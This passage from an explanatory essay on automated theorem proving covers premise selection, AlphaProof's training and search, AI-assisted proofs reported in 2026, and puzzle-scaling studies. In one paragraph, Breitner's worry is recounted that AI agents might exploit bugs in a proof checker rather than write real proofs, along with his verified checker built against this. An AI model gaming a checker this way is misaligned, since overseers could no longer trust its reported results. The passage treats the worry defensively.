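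Researchers have since tried to retrieve all the lemmas for a proof together. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) counts a search as successful only if its top results cover every group of premises in an expert's proof, and by this measure it beat all the premise-selection systems it was compared with. However, simple matching of words and symbols was still a strong way to find premises in *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026), a test with 801 computer science tasks. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a system for Isabelle that treats retrieved lemmas only as suggestions, so it can recover when retrieval goes wrong.

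Retrieval makes less difference to language models that write whole proofs (discussed in the next section). Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, gave five such models 488 competition problems, with and without lemmas from Mathlib and a map of how 364 basic results relate to one another. No form of help raised any model's success rate by more than three percentage points, while special training on Lean proofs raised it by 33 to 38 points. But the models solved different problems with different kinds of help, and always picking the best kind for each problem would let them solve between 6 and 58 per cent more problems than they do without help.

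All these methods need a question to start from. SInE begins with the symbols in the goal, and a learned selector looks for the lemmas nearest to the goal. So these methods do not help a program notice something nobody has asked about, such as a host having too few chairs. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could derive tens of billions of new statements from its store in a single step of reasoning, so it generally waits until someone asks it a question.

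## Have systems that learn from data overcome the explosion?

A premise selector chooses which lemmas a prover may use, but the prover still has to find the steps of the proof. In recent years, researchers have trained neural networks to propose those steps as well. By late 2026, people using such networks had settled questions that had been open for more than a century. The networks make the search much smaller, but it still grows, at a rate that depends on how good their guesses are.

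### Guessing and checking

Most of these systems combine a trained model that proposes the next step or a whole proof, a search procedure that selects which proposals to follow up, and a proof assistant, such as Lean, that accepts only valid steps.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, which was the greatest success of Davis's 1954 program. A proof has three steps:

1. Write the two numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*.
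2. Propose *k* + *m* as the number whose double is their sum.
3. Check by algebra that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).

The second step is the hard one for a machine, because it could build infinitely many expressions from *k* and *m*. The provers of the early 1960s tried such expressions in a fixed order. A model trained on thousands of proofs will probably propose *k* + *m* immediately. If it proposes *k* × *m* instead, the third step fails and the search continues with another expression.

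Suppose the model proposes the right step nine times in ten, and the system writes out whole proofs until one passes. A proof of 20 steps then takes about eight attempts on average, whereas ten equally plausible choices at every step would give 10²⁰ sequences to try. But a proof of 100 steps takes about 38,000 attempts, and one of 200 steps about 1.4 billion. Learning has reduced the base of the exponential from 10 to about 1.1, though the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

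Lemmas help even more. If the 200 steps divide into ten lemmas of 20 steps each, the system needs about eight attempts per lemma, or roughly 80 in all. But a person or a program has to guess which ten lemmas to prove.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works entirely inside Lean. Its neural network has about three billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The network takes in the current state of a proof, proposes next steps, and estimates how many steps remain. The estimate is necessary because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion.

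The network first trained on general text and computer code, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs people had written for Mathlib. The next stage needed far more problems than anyone had stated in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language, many of them in several ways. This produced 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025). Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement that a program can try to prove or disprove.

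AlphaProof then attempted these statements. Whenever it found a proof or disproof that Lean accepted, training adjusted the weights to make the successful steps more likely in similar situations. Each step counted against the score, which favoured short proofs. As the network improved on easy statements, it began to solve harder ones. DeepMind had used a similar method in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. This stage of AlphaProof's training took about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's neural-network processors running for 20 days.

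The search builds a tree of partial proofs and spends most of its effort on branches where the network rates the steps as likely and the remaining proof as short. Unlike a move in chess, a step in a proof can split a goal into several, all of which must be proved, such as one for odd numbers and one for even numbers. AlphaProof rates such a split by its hardest part, so that an easy case does not make a hopeless branch look promising.

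When this search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains further on that one problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including special cases, simpler versions and generalisations. AlphaProof trains on these as before and keeps retrying the original. The coding agent that wrote a separate SAT solver for each family of formulas specialised in a similar way, but AlphaProof specialises in a single problem.

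The main test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved, and DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, which Google DeepMind (2024) reported as the first AI result at the level of a silver medallist. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Contestants have nine hours for all six problems, whereas AlphaProof needed two or three days of extra training for each one it solved.

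In the paper's experiments on past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved a little over ten percentage points more of the problems when Hubert and colleagues raised the search from two chip-minutes per problem to 12 chip-hours, 360 times as much. Extra training on variants, with up to 500 chip-days per problem, added roughly another 15 points for a further thousandfold increase in computing. Such small gains are what one would expect if each slightly harder group of problems needs many times the search of the last. But the extra training also improved the proposals themselves, which a longer search could not do.

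### Heuristic knowledge in numerical form

The know-how in AlphaProof's network, such as which substitutions tend to work in a problem about functions and when to try induction, fits Lighthill's narrow meaning of "heuristic". Lighthill inferred from the success of such methods that people supplied the intelligence. People did supply Mathlib, the million problems and Lean. But nobody dictated rules to the programmers, as chemists did for DENDRAL, and most of the training came from proofs that AlphaProof had found. In 1973 Sutherland had seen no solution to the problem of making programs create their own heuristics. Practice with a proof checker is a solution for mathematics, because a program can find out for certain whether an attempt has succeeded.

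Minsky and Papert wanted organised knowledge and regarded learning by adjusting weights as a diversion, so they would have been surprised to find this knowledge stored in weights. Minsky's complaint that numbers hide the reasons behind them still holds, since nobody can tell from AlphaProof's three billion weights why it proposes a particular step. This matters less in a prover than he expected, because Lean checks the step whatever the reason for it.

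The opposition between "power" and "knowledge" fits AlphaProof badly. Its training method is uniform and depends on enormous computing power, but it produces specialised knowledge. Deduction still has the role McCarthy gave it in 1958, as a routine that does not depend on the subject matter, while something else selects its input.

McCarthy also wanted users to improve the program by telling it things. AlphaProof's users cannot do that, because its heuristics are not sentences, but language models have brought this part of his plan closer. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to turn a financial mathematics paper into a formal proof in Isabelle. Traytel says he knew almost nothing about the subject. He gave Claude the paper, encouraged it to keep going, and sometimes advised it to look in a library of existing proofs before defining a new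 concept. After three weeks of nearly continuous work, he had a finished proof of more than 100,000 lines. His advice about the library was a heuristic in plain English, and he did not have to know how Claude would use it.

### Proofs found in prose

AlphaProof worked entirely in Lean, but most of the best-known results since then have come from general language models that write their arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. At the 2025 Olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in English, within the time allowed to contestants. A proof in prose is shorter because the writer can skip routine steps, and a model can draw on far more mathematics than Mathlib contains. But no program checks the steps automatically, so a formal version usually follows.

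One example from August 2026 concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Claude was asked to attack the Riemann hypothesis and instead improved what mathematicians could prove about the share of these zeros that lie where they all would if the hypothesis were true. Claude wrote a paper on the result, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the argument while Claude worked with another employee on a separate version in Lean. All 650 ideas from Claude's first session had failed. In the second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself and ran some 2,400 commands. Claude still had to search, but it searched among whole ideas instead of single steps, so there were fewer alternatives and each took longer to test.

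Researchers working on the Navier–Stokes problem also used Lean to time-stamp their results, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). This let them claim a theorem before they had written a readable explanation. Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

OpenAI released hundreds of results together in October 2026 as prose papers, and most came from a single prompt. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day because of a sign error. About 38 of the 290 accompanying formal files did not state the theorem their paper claimed. A checker can still accept every step of such a file, because it does not compare the theorem in the file with the one in the paper.

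Novaknown also mentions that Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. This counts against any claim that the models discovered those 14 proofs. But finding a forgotten proof among millions of papers also avoids searching through possible proofs, and it is the kind of access to stored knowledge that Minsky thought programs lacked.

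### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof only as Lean code. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. However, the ideas seem to have come first in ordinary mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement that he and Claude discovered a proof and "also formalized the arguments".

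The proof starts from an analogy with a version of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version relies on how many times a polynomial is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge had found a simplified setting where part of the argument carried over, and he guided Claude to the right analogue of it. Claude then suggested imitating the missing ingredient with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has √X links, or a thousand when X is a million.

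A prover that tried steps in a fixed order would have had no practical chance of reaching this idea. The idea is much closer to the advice that Minsky and Papert thought mathematicians rely on, and Alpöge supplied some of that advice himself. Torres cites a contrast in *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work and the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. So the proof is stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can find together than of what a model can find alone, although Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

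The Lean and Mathlib communities took about a day to certify the proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts had examined its wording long before. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly that statement, which rules out the mismatch found in some of OpenAI's files. Several proof checkers written by different programmers then accepted the proof.

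Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that, earlier in the year, some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of writing the proof. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including some in the small central program that decides what Lean accepts. Breitner had seen no agent exploit one unasked, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's code.

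A much shorter version soon followed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. All six checkers that Rubinstein used accepted it, so most of the 17 million lines had been unnecessary. People still could not follow the whole argument. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove.

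### Long proofs and short ones

The invariant subspace problem led to a far shorter proof. It concerns operators, which are linear transformations, on an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. The problem is whether every operator that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor maps a smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, the answer is yes whenever the dimension is more than one.

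Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains how an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem in the negative on 14 November 2026. The model built a counterexample as the limit of operators based on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and showed that assuming an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier version of the problem. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator separate, while Claude joined copies of one block by small perturbations. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, then worked with the model on the wording. Anthropic released the five-page paper on 2 December, written in ordinary mathematical prose and accompanied by a Lean version.

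No program had compared the Lean version with the paper, and the two differ in small ways, such as an extra factor of two in one of the Lean estimates. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore compared the formal statement with the problem itself and found that they match. The audit also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered version. The proof passed three independent checkers.

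| Proof | Lines in Lean | Length in ordinary writing |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 129 pages |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million | more than 250,000 pages |
| Riemann hypothesis, shortened | 76,000 | – |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | 3,753 | 5 pages |

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, translated the known proof into Lean in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof relies on many earlier theorems, and Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way, averaging about 440 lines each. A program that had to find all 13 million lines in one uninterrupted search would have no chance, but the published proof showed Claude most of the places to split the work into smaller parts.

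The lengths in the table are a poor guide to how hard the proofs were to find. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find one argument that fits on five pages, while the longest first version shrank to 76,000 lines in five days. A program can handle a long proof if it can divide it well, but a short proof may not be found until someone thinks of the right construction.

### Puzzles of increasing size

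Puzzles can show how difficulty grows with size because, unlike famous theorems, they come in a series of graded sizes. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues used 1,000 logic-grid puzzles in *ZebraLogic* (2025). In such a puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, each with a different pet, drink and so on, and clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the tea drinker" determine who has what. Three houses with three features allow 216 possible arrangements, while six of each allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

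The table shows the share of puzzles that each of three models solved completely. Unlike GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

| Possible arrangements | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a thousand | 80.0% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| A thousand to a million | 19.6% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| A million to ten billion | 2.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% |
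| Over ten billion | 0.5% | 28.5% | 42.5% |

Training models to reason at length moved the decline to much larger puzzles but did not remove it. These models date from 2024 and January 2025, and those of late 2026 are far stronger, so the figures are useful for the shape of the decline but not for where it begins today.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, reported that reasoning models did well on small versions of the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

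Critics soon found faults in the design. Alex Lawsen pointed out that one puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test had counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with only solvable versions, and models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of space to list their moves. That is true of the largest towers, but it does not explain failures at around ten discs, where the 1,023 moves would have fitted easily. Dellibarda Varela's group still saw models struggle at about eight discs, even when the models could give the moves in stages.

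A deeper problem with using the Tower of Hanoi as evidence of a combinatorial explosion is that a player who knows the rule for solving it never has to search. The solution doubles in length with each disc, but a simple rule gives every move. The puzzle therefore tests whether a model can keep following a rule over a very long sequence of moves, and small errors alone can make its performance seem to collapse suddenly as discs are added. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right has an 88 per cent chance of completing the 127 moves for seven discs, a 36 per cent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten, and practically no chance of completing the 32,767 moves for 15.

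Elliot Meyerson and colleagues dealt with such errors in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave a small language model the rule and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer had clearly more votes than any other. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The method works because the rule divides the task into a million easy questions. Logic-grid puzzles and unsolved problems in mathematics have no such rule.

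### Handing the search to a solver

A language model can also translate a puzzle into clauses and leave the search to a SAT solver. The largest ZebraLogic puzzles need 216 true-or-false variables, one for each combination of house, feature and value. Stating that every house has exactly one value of each feature, and that every value belongs to exactly one house, takes 1,152 clauses, and the clues add some more. SAT solvers routinely handle millions of clauses, so they can easily solve these puzzles despite the 10¹⁷ possible arrangements.

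Liangming Pan and colleagues tested this division of work in 2023 with a system called Logic-LM. On five sets of reasoning problems, it scored on average 39 per cent higher than the same language models answering directly, and 18 per cent higher than the models reasoning step by step in prose.

The model's share of the work now grows with the number of clues instead of the number of arrangements. This is a great improvement, but translation mistakes still accumulate. If a model translates each clue correctly 98 per cent of the time, it gets all of a 20-clue puzzle right only about two times in three. The solver catches some mistakes. If no arrangement fits, the model has probably mistranslated a clue, and if several fit, it may have left one out. But a mistranslated clue can also leave exactly one arrangement, which is wrong, and the solver will return it with a valid proof.

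Calling a solver removes the decline that comes from searching, unless the resulting formula is hard for solvers, such as one that encodes a large pigeonhole puzzle.
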